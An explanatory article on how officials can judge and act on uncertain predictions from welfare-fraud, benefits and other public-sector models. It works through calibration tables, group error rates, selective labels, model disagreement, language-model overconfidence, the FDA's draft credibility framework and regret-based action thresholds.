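# How officials should decide when an AI system's predictions are unreliable

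## How do predictions enter official decisions, and what makes them uncertain?

Public agencies usually have more cases than their staff can examine, so many now use predictive models to help decide whom to investigate, how much support to grant and, more recently, what rules to write. A predictive model uses an agency's records to estimate something the agency does not yet know, such as whether a benefit claim contains an error. In machine learning, a computer works out the rule for making this estimate from past cases, while other systems use fixed formulas that people wrote. Either kind can be wrong, but the official who receives the estimate still has to decide what to do about the case.

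### From record to official act

Amsterdam is an unusually well-documented example because the city gave its code and documents to journalists who asked for them. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes Smart Check, a machine-learning model the city built to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. The model calculated a score from 15 facts about an applicant's behaviour and circumstances. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit the home. A high score did not automatically lead to rejection. The city tried the model on live applications in 2023 and shelved it that November.

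The number is a **score**, a number or category that a model gives a case, meant to reflect how likely some outcome is. The 0.56 is a **threshold**, the score at or above which the agency acts. The data don't determine whether the threshold should be 0.56 or 0.7, so somebody has to choose it. The applicant experiences the official act that follows, and agencies differ a good deal in how closely they tie that act to the score. For example, the Dutch Algorithm Register, the government's public list of such systems, includes a model that scores people already receiving benefits. The municipality uses the score only to invite people for an interview, after which an employee decides whether they are entitled to the money.

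Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) separates the two further. It runs a machine-learning model on requests for advances, which are early payments available to new claimants of Universal Credit. According to the public record of the system, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent, and high-risk requests go to an employee who approves or declines them. The employee isn't shown the score or told that the model picked the case, and some of the cases they review are included only as controls. In October 2026, the department said in an answer published as UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that it does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. The record and the answer are compatible if checking a request before payment does not count as a fraud investigation, a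 distinction that may not be obvious to a claimant whose payment is delayed by a day.

Hiding the score guards against **automation bias**, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence against it. An **override** is an official's decision that departs from the model's output.

### A benefits office with 10,000 claims

In a hypothetical example, a benefits office has overpaid 500 of its 10,000 claims. Its model flags 1,000 claims for checking, and 300 of those turn out to be overpaid.

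| | Overpaid | Paid correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 8,800 | 9,000 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The **base rate**, the share of cases in which the outcome occurs, is 500 in 10,000, or 5 percent. A **false positive** is a case that the agency acts on even though it did not warrant action. There are 700 of these, so 70 percent of the flags are wrong. A **false negative** is a case that warranted action but did not get it. There are 200 of these, so the office misses 40 percent of its overpayments.

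The model finds six times as many overpayments as staff would find by picking 1,000 claims at random, which would turn up about 50. DWP's real model does less well on a similar comparison. The department's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports a yield 2.9 times that of a random sample. Most flags in the invented office are wrong because overpayment is rare. The 700 correct claims flagged by mistake are only about 7 percent of the 9,500 correct claims, but they still outnumber the overpaid claims that the model catches.

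Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The model sorts 9,100 of the 10,000 claims correctly, or 91 percent, while a model that flagged no claims would be correct for 95 percent.

**Calibration** is a separate property, which a model has if its scores match, on average, how often the outcome occurs. About 20 percent of cases scored at 20 percent, for example, should have the outcome. If the office's model scored every flagged claim at 30 percent and every other claim at 2.2 percent, it would be perfectly calibrated, but 70 percent of its flags would still be wrong. A well-calibrated model may therefore be poor at distinguishing one claimant from another.

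A real office that checked only the flagged claims could fill in only the top row of the table. It would not know about the 200 missed overpayments unless it also checked some claims the model had not flagged. This is the problem of **selective labels**, in which outcomes are recorded only for cases the agency acted on. It complicates **validation**, which means testing a model against known outcomes for the task and population in which it will be used.

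### Checks, entitlements and general rules

The benefits office uses its model to rank people for checks. This use probably tolerates errors in the scores best, because mainly the order of the cases matters. If every score were double what it should be, the same 1,000 claims would still rank highest. *Bridging the gap* (2024), a review of predictive models in the public sector by Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, describes the common arrangement in which an agency acts on as many top-ranked cases as its staff and budget allow. Several American states do something similar with food assistance. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, by Blake, names Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia among those that have paid for AI tools to flag possible problems in people's cases.

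The size of a score matters more when officials use it to set an entitlement, because it helps determine how much a person receives. A score that is double or half what it should be changes someone's income or care even if it ranks everyone correctly. Australia plans to use an algorithm to determine funding for disabled people. Weisenberger (2026) found in a critical September report, *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*, that the algorithm still lacked validation and had not been approved by the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medical products in Australia.

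A model can also inform a general rule, such as a limit on ozone in the air. Officials then have no series of similar decisions in which to count the model's mistakes, because one limit applies to everybody, perhaps for years. The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI’s Overconfidence* uses the ozone limit to argue that American officials could not defend a new one in court by pointing to an AI recommendation. They would have to show that they had reviewed the health evidence, considered alternatives (including leaving the limit alone) and reasoned their way to their choice. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, to use a language model to help rescind half of all federal regulations.

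### Where the uncertainty comes from

Part of the uncertainty is chance. Two job seekers with identical files can fare differently over a year because one happens to hear about a vacancy from a neighbour. Writing about medicine, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* that such differences do not make a prediction wrong. A risk of 30 percent describes the group of people whose files look the same. Adding a fact to a person's file puts them in a different group with a different risk, so there is no single true figure for the individual that a better model would find.

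The rest of the uncertainty comes from ignorance of one sort or another, and Barreñada and colleagues measured how much of it more data would remove. They set aside 100 patients with ovarian tumours and repeatedly trained models on other patients to estimate each one's risk of cancer. At first the models differed only in which 400 patients they were trained on. For the average patient, the middle 95 percent of the estimates covered a range of 22 percentage points. On average, 6 percent of the models disagreed with the majority about whether a patient's risk was above the threshold for surgery. With 10,000 training patients, the range shrank to 4 points and the disagreement to 1 percent. Too little data can therefore make predictions much less certain, but an agency can often fix this by getting more.

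They then varied choices that developers make and users rarely hear about: the type of model, how tumour size was defined, how missing values were handled and which hospital supplied the training patients. Across the 594 combinations, the range was 39 points even with 10,000 training patients, and 11 percent of models disagreed with the majority, hardly fewer than the 12 percent with 400. Average performance across the 100 patients barely changed throughout, so a developer who built any one of these models and tested it in the usual way would have had little reason to worry.

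A benefits office should not assume that the 39-point figure applies to its own predictions. More than a third of the tumours were malignant, and estimates vary less when the outcome is rare. The larger training sets were also synthetic, generated from data on about 1,000 real patients. But the finding that two reasonably good models can give similar results for a population and different predictions for the same person does not depend on anything specific to cancer.

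A dataset can also be large overall but include few people from one group. In DWP's assessment, the Advances model was 49 times as likely to refer claimants aged 66 and over as those aged 35 to 44, and the older group's referrals were less than a quarter as likely to be correct. Because the older group made up 0.1 percent of the data, the department reasonably advises caution about these figures, but the small numbers may also be why the model does badly with this group.

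Collecting more records does not fix wrong or missing inputs if the new records have the same faults. If an employer reports wages under the wrong month, the model will calculate a score from the wrong month. Among the ovarian patients, 31 percent had no value for an important blood marker, so the researchers had to estimate it from the other measurements. An official usually cannot tell from the finished score which inputs were observed and which were estimated.

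It is harder to notice when a model's target is only a proxy for what the agency cares about. Amsterdam wanted to find incorrect applications, but its model predicted whether an application was "investigation worthy", a label that came from earlier investigations and that the city admitted was open to interpretation. The model was therefore partly predicting what caseworkers had found suspicious in the past. DWP counts a referral as correct when an employee then refuses the payment. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports about 7,000 such refusals over three years, but nobody has established that each was a fraud. In American food assistance, as Blake notes, the official error rate includes underpayments, so a model trained to find "errors" could correctly flag a household that the state owes money.

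The choice of what to predict can change who bears the burden. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite two examples of problems that more data would not have solved. A health model used expected cost as a stand-in for need and so understated the needs of Black patients, who had lower bills than white patients with similar needs. In research on American tax audits, predicting the amount of misreported income, rather than just the probability of misreporting, spread audits much more evenly between poor and rich.

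Finally, the people a model assesses may differ from those in its training data, either because the population has changed or because the data never represented it. In Amsterdam, more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy" because they came from past investigations, while the city's ordinary process flagged about 7 percent of beneficiaries. The model flagged too many people when it was used on applicants in general, and Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was too low for the real population. Labour markets and benefit rules also change, and people who want to evade a check learn what triggers it.

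An agency's own actions can do the same. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues give the example of an employment office that used to give extra help to one group of job seekers. Because the help worked, the group looks low-risk in the records. A model trained on those records will recommend withdrawing the help, and if the office does so, the risk will come back.

Language models have these difficulties and others. For *Deploying AI in Uncertain Environments* (2025), Elliott asked GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, questions from real American court cases. The answer occasionally changed when he repeated the same prompt, and the quality varied with the framing. One question was whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping. No record would settle this, because the answer depends on how someone with authority reads the word. Elliott calls this social uncertainty, and distinguishes it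 from technical uncertainty, which comes from noisy or incomplete data.

*The Statistical Compass* (2026), a statistics text, says that some uncertainties in deployed systems can be written as probabilities, while others are better treated as questions about the design or as warnings that the target has changed. Uncertainty that can't be given a credible probability is called **ambiguity**. A confidence interval printed beside a score normally covers the effect of limited data but not ambiguity.

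### Automated uncertainty

Agencies had methods for dealing with uncertain science long before they had predictive models. In *Automated uncertainty*, an article on European Union administrative law, Almada (2023) argues that these methods only partly carry over to AI. Almada uses "automated uncertainty" for the uncertainty that stems from the use of AI in the public sector, and ties it closely to the technical opacity of the systems. Unlike scientific uncertainty, which concerns the facts, automated uncertainty also affects the structures through which an administration reaches its decisions.

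An agency setting an ozone limit may not know how much harm ozone does at a given concentration. It can address this scientific uncertainty by commissioning studies, hearing experts who disagree and recording why it chose the limit. If a model recommends the limit, the scientific uncertainty remains, but officials may also be unable to tell which evidence produced the recommendation, or whether a developer's choice of data settled a policy question without officials noticing. It may even be unclear who made the decision. The agency will then struggle to give reasons for the limit, even if the recommendation is good, and more studies of ozone would not help.

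Officials have always relied on experts whose reasoning they could not follow, and Almada's article, a research agenda, does not measure how often the problem arises. But a model repeats the same unexplained step in every file it handles, and its developers often choose what it predicts and which cases it learns from before any official opens a file. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues say that choosing what to predict is often a policy choice, which developers should not make alone.

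### Two questions

Even if the benefits office knew every figure in its table, it could not decide what to do from those figures alone, because the decision also depends on what happens to a flagged claim. If a check means one phone call, staff might reasonably check all 1,000 flagged claims, knowing that about 700 calls will find nothing wrong. But having 70 percent of flags be false is very hard to defend if a flag stops the payment.

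The office could also allow **abstention**, where the model gives no answer on some claims and staff decide them in another way. If the office cannot put a credible probability on an error, it can use a decision rule that doesn't need one. **Maximin** picks the option with the best worst-case result. **Minimax regret** picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where **regret** is the gap between the result of a choice and the best result available in the same circumstances.

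An agency can't tell from these rules how reliable the scores are, and even testing the scores won't show how much a stopped payment matters to the person who was counting on it. The agency therefore has to decide separately how unsure to be and what to do given that doubt.

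## How can an agency find out how unreliable a score is?

The most direct way to test a score is to compare it with what happened. The benefits office could check all 10,000 of one year's claims by hand and see how often claims with a given score were overpaid. Few offices could afford to check every claim, but this is the easiest case to start with.

### Comparing scores with outcomes

Suppose the office flags any claim that scores 20 percent or more. It sorts the claims into bands by score, then compares each band's average score with the share of its claims that were overpaid.

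| Score | Claims | Average score | Overpaid | Share overpaid | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 7,000 | 2% | 70 | 1% | 1 point |
| 5% to under 20% | 2,000 | 9% | 130 | 6.5% | 2.5 points |
| 20% to under 50% | 800 | 25% | 220 | 27.5% | 2.5 points |
| 50% and over | 200 | 70% | 80 | 40% | 30 points |

The two highest bands hold the same 1,000 flagged claims as before, 300 of which were overpaid. The scores are roughly right for 98 percent of claims and far too high for the rest. An office that trusted the scores would expect to be wrong about 60 of the 200 claimants in the highest band, but it would be wrong about 120.

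The **expected calibration error** is the average gap, weighted by the share of claims in each band. Here it is 0.70 × 1 + 0.20 × 2.5 + 0.08 × 2.5 + 0.02 × 30 = 2.0 points, which seems very good. The **maximum calibration error** is the largest gap in any band, here 30 points. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests using the maximum for risk-averse uses, because the average can be low even when some gaps are large. In this office, the 30-point gap is in the claims that staff would probably treat most severely.

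The maximum has a weakness too, because bands with few claims can distort it. If the highest band held only five claims, one more overpayment would move its rate by 20 percentage points. *Socrates Loss* (2026) leaves the measure out of its tests for this reason.

Both figures also depend on where the office draws the bands. If it merged the two highest, the merged band would have an average score of 34 percent, and the share overpaid would be 30 percent. The expected error would fall to 1.6 points and the maximum to 4, even though no score had changed. Choosing the bands more carefully doesn't fully solve this problem. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, note that nobody can estimate expected calibration error with guaranteed accuracy without making some assumptions. They propose comparing cases with neighboring scores instead of using fixed bands.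 An agency that gets a single calibration figure from a vendor should therefore ask for the table behind it, including the number of cases in each band.

Calibration is worth this trouble because officials can base plans on calibrated scores. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, proves that if a predictor is calibrated, treating its probabilities as true gives the best average result of any rule that relies only on the predictor. But the guarantee doesn't apply to each case, and a calibrated model may still be poor at telling claimants apart.

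An agency can't learn any of this from the accuracy figure. The figure depends only on which side of the threshold each claim falls, so it would be 91 percent whether the average score in the highest band was 70 percent or 40 percent.

### Errors by group

Overall accuracy can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose 2,000 of the claimants have irregular earnings and 8,000 have steady ones, and the office counts its errors separately for each group.

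| | Irregular earnings | Steady earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Overpaid | 225 | 275 |
| Flagged | 650 | 350 |
| Flagged and overpaid | 195 | 105 |
| Share of flags that are right | 30% | 30% |
| Share of correct claims flagged | 26% | 3% |
| Share of overpayments missed | 13% | 62% |
| Accuracy | 76% | 95% |

In both groups, 30 percent of flags are right. But among people whose claims are correct, those with irregular earnings are eight times as likely to be flagged as those with steady earnings. The model also misses most of the overpayments to people with steady earnings. An office that reported only the 30 percent figure could truthfully say that its flags were equally reliable for both groups while leaving out both of these problems.

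The best-known real case is a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. *The Inescapability of Uncertainty*, a 2016 Data & Society essay by the computer scientists Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach, describes an investigation of the score by the news organisation ProPublica. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled medium or high risk. The score's designers replied that defendants at the same risk level were equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race.

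Both sides could be right. If the predicted outcome is more common in one group than in the other and the model makes mistakes, its flags cannot be equally reliable for both groups and also have equal rates of false positives and false negatives. An agency can measure each difference through testing, but it still has to decide which differences it can defend.

### A trial on later claims

Developers usually test a model on records randomly held back from training. These records come from the same period as the training data, so the same benefit rules, forms and staff habits shaped them. A harder and more useful test is to freeze the model and the threshold, apply them to the office's next year of claims, and wait for the outcomes.

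If the rules on reporting earnings changed in April, for instance, the share of correct flags might fall from 30 percent to 18 percent, but a test on held-back records from the previous year would still show about 30 percent. Staff should not see the scores during the trial, because they might then check high-scoring claims more closely and find more errors there, which would make the model look better than it is.

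The trial has to take place in the office that will use the model. Another office may serve different people or record the same facts differently, so a good result there is weak evidence that the model will work in this one.

### The claims nobody checked

All these tests require the office to know which claims were overpaid. Because of selective labels, it normally knows this only for the 1,000 flagged claims, of which 300 were overpaid.

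On that evidence alone, anywhere from none to all of the other 9,000 could be overpaid. The overall overpayment rate could be between 3 and 93 percent, and the model could be catching anywhere from all of the overpayments to about 3 percent of them. Staff would be right to dismiss the upper end as absurd, but they would be relying on their general knowledge of claimants, because the data do not rule it out.

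Collecting the same kind of records for ten years would give the office 100,000 claims but leave the range at 3 to 93 percent. In *Acceptance speech*, given for a BBVA Foundation award, the economist Charles Manski (2026) distinguishes statistical imprecision, which disappears in large samples, from identification problems, which come from weak data or limited understanding and remain however large the sample is. Researchers routinely report statistical imprecision. With identification problems, they may only be able to give bounds, such as the range here, and then narrow them with assumptions they can defend.

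If the office counted every unchecked claim as correct, it would record an overpayment rate of 3 percent instead of 5, and an accuracy of 93 percent instead of 91. It would also conclude that the model catches every overpayment, when it misses 200.

The shortcut does more harm if the office uses these records to improve the model. In the calibration table, the two lowest bands would show no overpayments, so their scores would look too high. A developer who lowered those scores to match would do so for 9,000 claims, including 200 real overpayments. A model retrained on these records would learn from those 200 as examples of correct claims. If a rival model flagged 100 of them, the office would count 100 false positives and might reject the better model.

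The obvious way to estimate how many overpayments the model misses is to check a random sample of the claims it didn't flag. If the office checked 900 of these and found 20 overpaid, it could estimate that the model had missed about 120 to 300 overpayments in total.

For some decisions, the missing outcomes are those of the people the agency acted against. A court that keeps a defendant in jail until trial can't find out, even by checking the file later, whether that person would have turned up if released.

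### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even when the records are complete and the model tests well, a person's score can depend on which of several equally accurate models the developer happened to choose, as it did in the ovarian tumour study by Barreñada and colleagues. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) calls this **predictive multiplicity**.

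Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) give a more direct example from criminal justice in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. Using ProPublica's data on American defendants, they found the most accurate model of a simple type, then searched for others that were nearly as accurate but disagreed with it as much as possible. One model that was 1 percent less accurate gave the opposite prediction for more than 17 percent of the defendants. For 44 percent of all defendants, at least one model within that 1 percent margin would have reversed the prediction.

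These are worst-case figures, because the researchers were looking for disagreement. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) argues that the number of good alternative models matters less than how much their predictions overlap, and that the problem may be far milder than worst-case analysis suggests. The 44 percent is still relevant to a defendant who wants to know whether any reasonable model would have given a different answer. But an agency that wants to know how often an ordinary change of model would alter its decisions needs an average, which could be much lower.

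An agency can measure how unreliable a score is on its own cases by training several models that perform about equally well and counting how often they disagree about each person. If nine out of ten models put a claimant above the threshold, the flag does not depend much on the developer's choices, but if only five do, it depends largely on which model the developer chose.

But models that agree can still be wrong. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that combining models made predictions more stable and more accurate, but on a set of X-rays, the combined models kept some errors that the individual models had consistently made. Models that learn from the same biased records will tend to share the bias. A disagreement between models also may not change what happens to anyone. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that research on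 multiplicity has generally not tested whether differences in scores affect people's decisions.

### How predictable are people's lives?

Sometimes no available model predicts well. The classic demonstration is the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg, Kindel et al., 2020). The organisers gave researchers nearly 13,000 variables from a long-running study of more than 4,000 American families with children born around 2000. The data had been collected between the child's birth and age nine. The organisers asked the researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

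160 teams submitted predictions, many of them using machine learning. The organisers scored them on a scale where 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 is perfect. The best predictions scored only about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables, chosen by a researcher who knew the field, did almost as well.

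Prediction methods have improved a great deal since then. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) used interviews with 40 of the families to examine whether better methods would have succeeded. The paper divides prediction error into two parts. Learning error comes from having too few cases or a poor method, and better technology can reduce it. Irreducible error remains even for the best possible model, because the data leave out something that affected the outcome. Perhaps nobody asked about it, or it happened after the last survey. The paper concludes that we should expect many life outcomes to be hard to predict even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

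Forty interviews cannot establish how much of the error was irreducible, and a few thousand families is a small training set by current standards. The result is still a good reason to doubt a vendor who promises accurate forecasts of people's lives from administrative records. It has less bearing on the benefits office, because that office's model estimates whether a payment is already wrong. An employment service that predicts who will be out of work in a year has a task much closer to the Challenge. Either office can compare its model with a four-variable one, which takes little work and shows whether the added complexity improves the predictions.

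### How doubt gets lost on the way to the official

An agency may know a lot about a model's errors and still not tell the staff who use it. Often it gives them a label instead of the score. If the benefits office called every claim above its threshold "high risk", claims scored at 21 percent and 90 percent would look the same to staff, while one scored at 19 percent would look safe. Staff might reasonably take "high risk" to mean "probably overpaid", although 70 percent of the claims with that label are not overpaid.

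Showing the exact score isn't a complete solution, because a figure like 27.4 percent looks more certain than it is. The Data & Society essay compares such predictions to bathroom scales that measure to the nearest ounce. Even with scales that precise, you may not be able to tell whether a pound lost since yesterday is meaningful or random fluctuation.

Language models make the problem worse by answering in fluent prose that sounds much the same whether or not the answer is right. An official can ask the model how confident it is, but the reply is also generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right when they do. The confidence figures a model gives could still be useful, and several groups have tested them.

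*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025, found that the models' stated confidence averaged 88 percent, while 79 percent of their answers were right. The gap depended strongly on difficulty, with the models underconfident on easy questions and most overconfident on hard ones. In one task, the models guessed a person's age at death from the person's sex and current age, then gave the probability that the guess was close. When "close" meant within a year, they gave an average of 34 percent, but the true figure, based on American life tables, was under 10 percent.

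Weak models can be far more overconfident. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models that got only 16 to 29 percent of the questions right on a difficult ten-option exam. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. This matters for agencies that run small models on their own computers to save money or protect data.

More recent models vary a lot. In July 2026, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported results for 15 models on 200 four-option questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a model that guessed at random and gave 25 percent each time would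 score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for best at 0.103, but five models did worse than the random guesser would. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. An agency that tests the large version of a model and then deploys the cheaper one may learn very little from its test.

The Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) compared confidence with accuracy directly, on a task closer to office work. In September 2026, six models answered 41 questions, three times each, by searching folders of invented financial documents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence above 90 percent. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98 percent, but about 82 percent of them were right. In the same confidence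 range, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was almost perfectly calibrated when the folder held only relevant documents, and about 5 points overconfident when it also held irrelevant ones.

When the irrelevant documents were included, the six models gave 72 percent of their wrong answers with at least 80 percent confidence. That figure is uncertain because the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong. A provisional regrading lowered the share to about half, which still left many confident mistakes.

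A current language model's stated confidence can be informative, but how informative depends on the model and the task. An agency can measure this with the same kind of table it would use for a fraud score. It would collect questions from its own work whose answers are known, sort the model's answers by stated confidence, and count how many in each band were right.

### Incredible certitude

Agencies and researchers were hiding uncertainty long before language models. Manski calls this practice **incredible certitude**. Analysts make strong assumptions they cannot support, then present the exact conclusions that follow. In *Credible Planning under Uncertainty*, Manski argues that this leads governments to choose the policy that would be best if the assumptions were true. Officials who believe the predictions are accurate will also see no reason to pay for research that might improve them,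 or to consider how to cope if they are wrong.

One motive for making strong assumptions is technical. Economists like to work out the best policy, and they can do so only if they assume that they know enough about the consequences. Manski's earlier book *Public Policy in an Uncertain World* (2013) puts more weight on incentives. The scientific community rewards strong, novel findings, and the public rewards simple analyses that end in a clear recommendation. Manski also retells a possibly apocryphal story in which President Lyndon Johnson said "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number" to an economist who had given him a forecast as a range.

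The same incentives could affect predictive models. A vendor who admits that a claimant's score could be anywhere from 10 to 50 percent may lose the contract to one who gives only a single score of 27 percent. The manager who buys the model has to defend the purchase, and a single accuracy figure makes that easier.

Johnson had a point, because an official must eventually approve or refuse a claim, and a range does not determine which. But the range can change what the official does first. Someone who knows that a score is very uncertain might phone the claimant before stopping a payment. Manski disputes the idea that policymakers and the public cannot cope with uncertainty, and expects practice to improve as more people realise that false certainty does harm.

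### The FDA's credibility framework

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed a way to decide how much testing a model needs. Its draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), is for companies that use AI to produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. It does not cover AI used to discover drugs or do routine office work.

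The framework has seven steps. The company defines the question it wants to answer, specifies what the model will contribute, and assesses the risk. It then plans its tests, runs them, documents the results, and decides whether the model is adequate for that use. FDA encourages companies to discuss the risk and the plan with the agency early.

The third step is to assess model risk, which depends on the model's influence (how much the answer relies on it compared with other evidence) and the consequence of a wrong decision. FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and a company wants a model to decide which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation. Nothing else would inform the decision and a mistake could kill someone, so the risk is high. In the second, a model checks images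 of vials to see whether they contain the right amount of an injectable drug. A mistake would again be serious, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch. This lowers the model's influence, so the overall risk is medium.

Neither rating depends on how accurate the model is. The ratings determine how strict the tests should be and how much the company should disclose. Companies should test the model on data independent of the data used to develop it, give a confidence interval with every performance estimate, and explain how they estimated the uncertainty of the predictions. If a person will work with the model, companies should evaluate the person and the model together. They should keep monitoring the model while it is in use, because its performance can change when the incoming data change.

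If the evidence is too weak, the company can add other evidence so that it relies less on the prediction, test more rigorously, collect more data, introduce safeguards or change the modelling approach. If these steps don't work, it has to revise or drop the proposed use.

The approach would also work well for the benefits office, which should demand much stronger evidence for the same model if its flags stop payments than if they only lead to a phone call. But the draft sets no numerical pass mark, so a company or an office would have some room to go easy on its own model.

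FDA issued the document for comment in January 2025 and marked it "not for implementation". Even a final version would contain recommendations, which companies could meet in other ways. RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* reports that the agency's drug centre plans to issue AI guidance, but this may be a different document. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported in July that the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer had all left. The acting commissioner said that AI was still a top priority. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft lists as the drug centre's contact, told Bilodeau that it was unclear who was now leading the agency-wide work. FDA (2026) explains on its website that, under an executive order, the agency now calls AI "super intelligence", so anyone searching for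 a final version may need to use that term.

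## Where should the threshold for action lie when scores may be off?

Testing a model shows how far to trust a score, but not how high the score must be before an agency acts. If the score is calibrated, that threshold depends only on how much the agency would gain by being right and lose by being wrong.

### The threshold for a calibrated score

Let P be the gain from acting on an overpaid claim, compared with leaving it alone, and L the loss from acting on a correct one. If the probability of overpayment is p, acting is worthwhile on average when the expected gain, p × P, is at least the expected loss, (1 − p) × L. This means p must be at least L/(P + L).

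If the benefits office only phones the claimant, a needless call does little harm. Suppose catching an overpayment does 19 times as much good as a needless call does harm, so that P is 19 and L is 1. The threshold is then 1/20, or 5 percent. For every 20 claims scored at 5 percent, the calls would catch one overpayment on average, which would just make up for the 19 needless calls.

If the office stops the payment instead, a mistake could leave someone unable to pay the rent. With P at 1 and L at 19, the threshold is 19/20, or 95 percent. That is 90 percentage points higher than in the other case, even though the model and its scores are the same.

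*Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) traces this formula to medical papers that Pauker and Kassirer published in 1975 and 1980. Doctors still use thresholds of this kind. One American guideline recommends considering preventive drugs when a woman's predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer is above 1.66 percent. That threshold fits the formula if the drugs help a woman who would otherwise get cancer about 59 times as much as they harm one who would not.

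P is easy to get wrong because it is the difference between two outcomes. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) repeats an example about bowel cancer in which a missed cancer counts as −100, a detected one as −11 and a needless procedure as −1. P is 89, not 100, because detecting the cancer doesn't undo all of the harm. A benefits office that can recover only half of an overpayment should likewise count only that half.

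The guarantee Simeone proved for calibrated scores doesn't depend on P and L. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) explains that it holds whatever value the person acting on the score places on each outcome. The office could therefore use one calibrated score for both phone calls and stopped payments.

The damage from an uncalibrated score depends on the decision. In the office's calibration table, the 200 claims in the highest band had an average score of 70 percent, but only 40 percent of them were overpaid. For a phone call with a threshold of 5 percent, this 30-point error is harmless, because both figures are far above the threshold. But if P and L were equal, the threshold would be 50 percent. If the office then acted on all 200 claims, it would be right on 80 and wrong on 120, and would end up 40 units worse off than if it had left them alone.

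*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) measures calibration error by this kind of loss. It also defines a worst-case version, the largest loss across all possible decisions with payoffs on a fixed scale. An agency that knows which decision it will use the score for needs only the loss for that decision.

Perfect calibration is not always worth the loss of other qualities. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) shows that a miscalibrated but informative predictor can beat a calibrated one that provides little information. If the office gave every claim a score of 5 percent, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 20 percent the office would never check anyone. That threshold corresponds to P = 4 and L = 1, values at which the office gains 300 × 4 − 700 = 500 units by using its imperfect model.

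### A score that may be ten points out

Suppose a claim scores 96 percent and the office is considering stopping the payment. The office knows from testing that scores can be off by up to 10 points in either direction, but it doesn't know which way this one is off. The true rate of overpayment among claims like this one could be anywhere from 86 to 100 percent.

Stopping the payment gains p − 19(1 − p), or 20p − 19, compared with leaving it alone. If the true value of p is 86 percent, the gain is −1.8, so an official who stops the payment has a regret of 1.8. If it is 100 percent, the gain is 1, so an official who leaves the payment alone has a regret of 1.

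| | Regret if the truth is 86% | Regret if the truth is 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the payment | 1.8 | 0 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 1.0 |

An official who wants to keep the largest possible regret small should leave the payment alone, even though the score is above the 95 percent threshold.

This happens because a probability can't exceed 100 percent, so the score could be 10 points too high but only 4 points too low. If probabilities could reach 106 percent, the regret from leaving the payment alone could be as high as 2.2, and the official should stop it. Dominitz and Manski's simple rule for a single case is to act if the midpoint of the possible range is above the threshold. Here the midpoint is 93 percent, which is below the 95 percent threshold, so the official should leave the payment alone.

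In the opposite case, a claim scores 4 percent and the office is considering a phone call. The true figure lies between 0 and 14 percent, and the midpoint, 7 percent, is above the threshold of 5 percent. The regret could be as high as 1.8 if the official doesn't call, but only 1 if the official does. The official should therefore call, even though the score itself is below the threshold.

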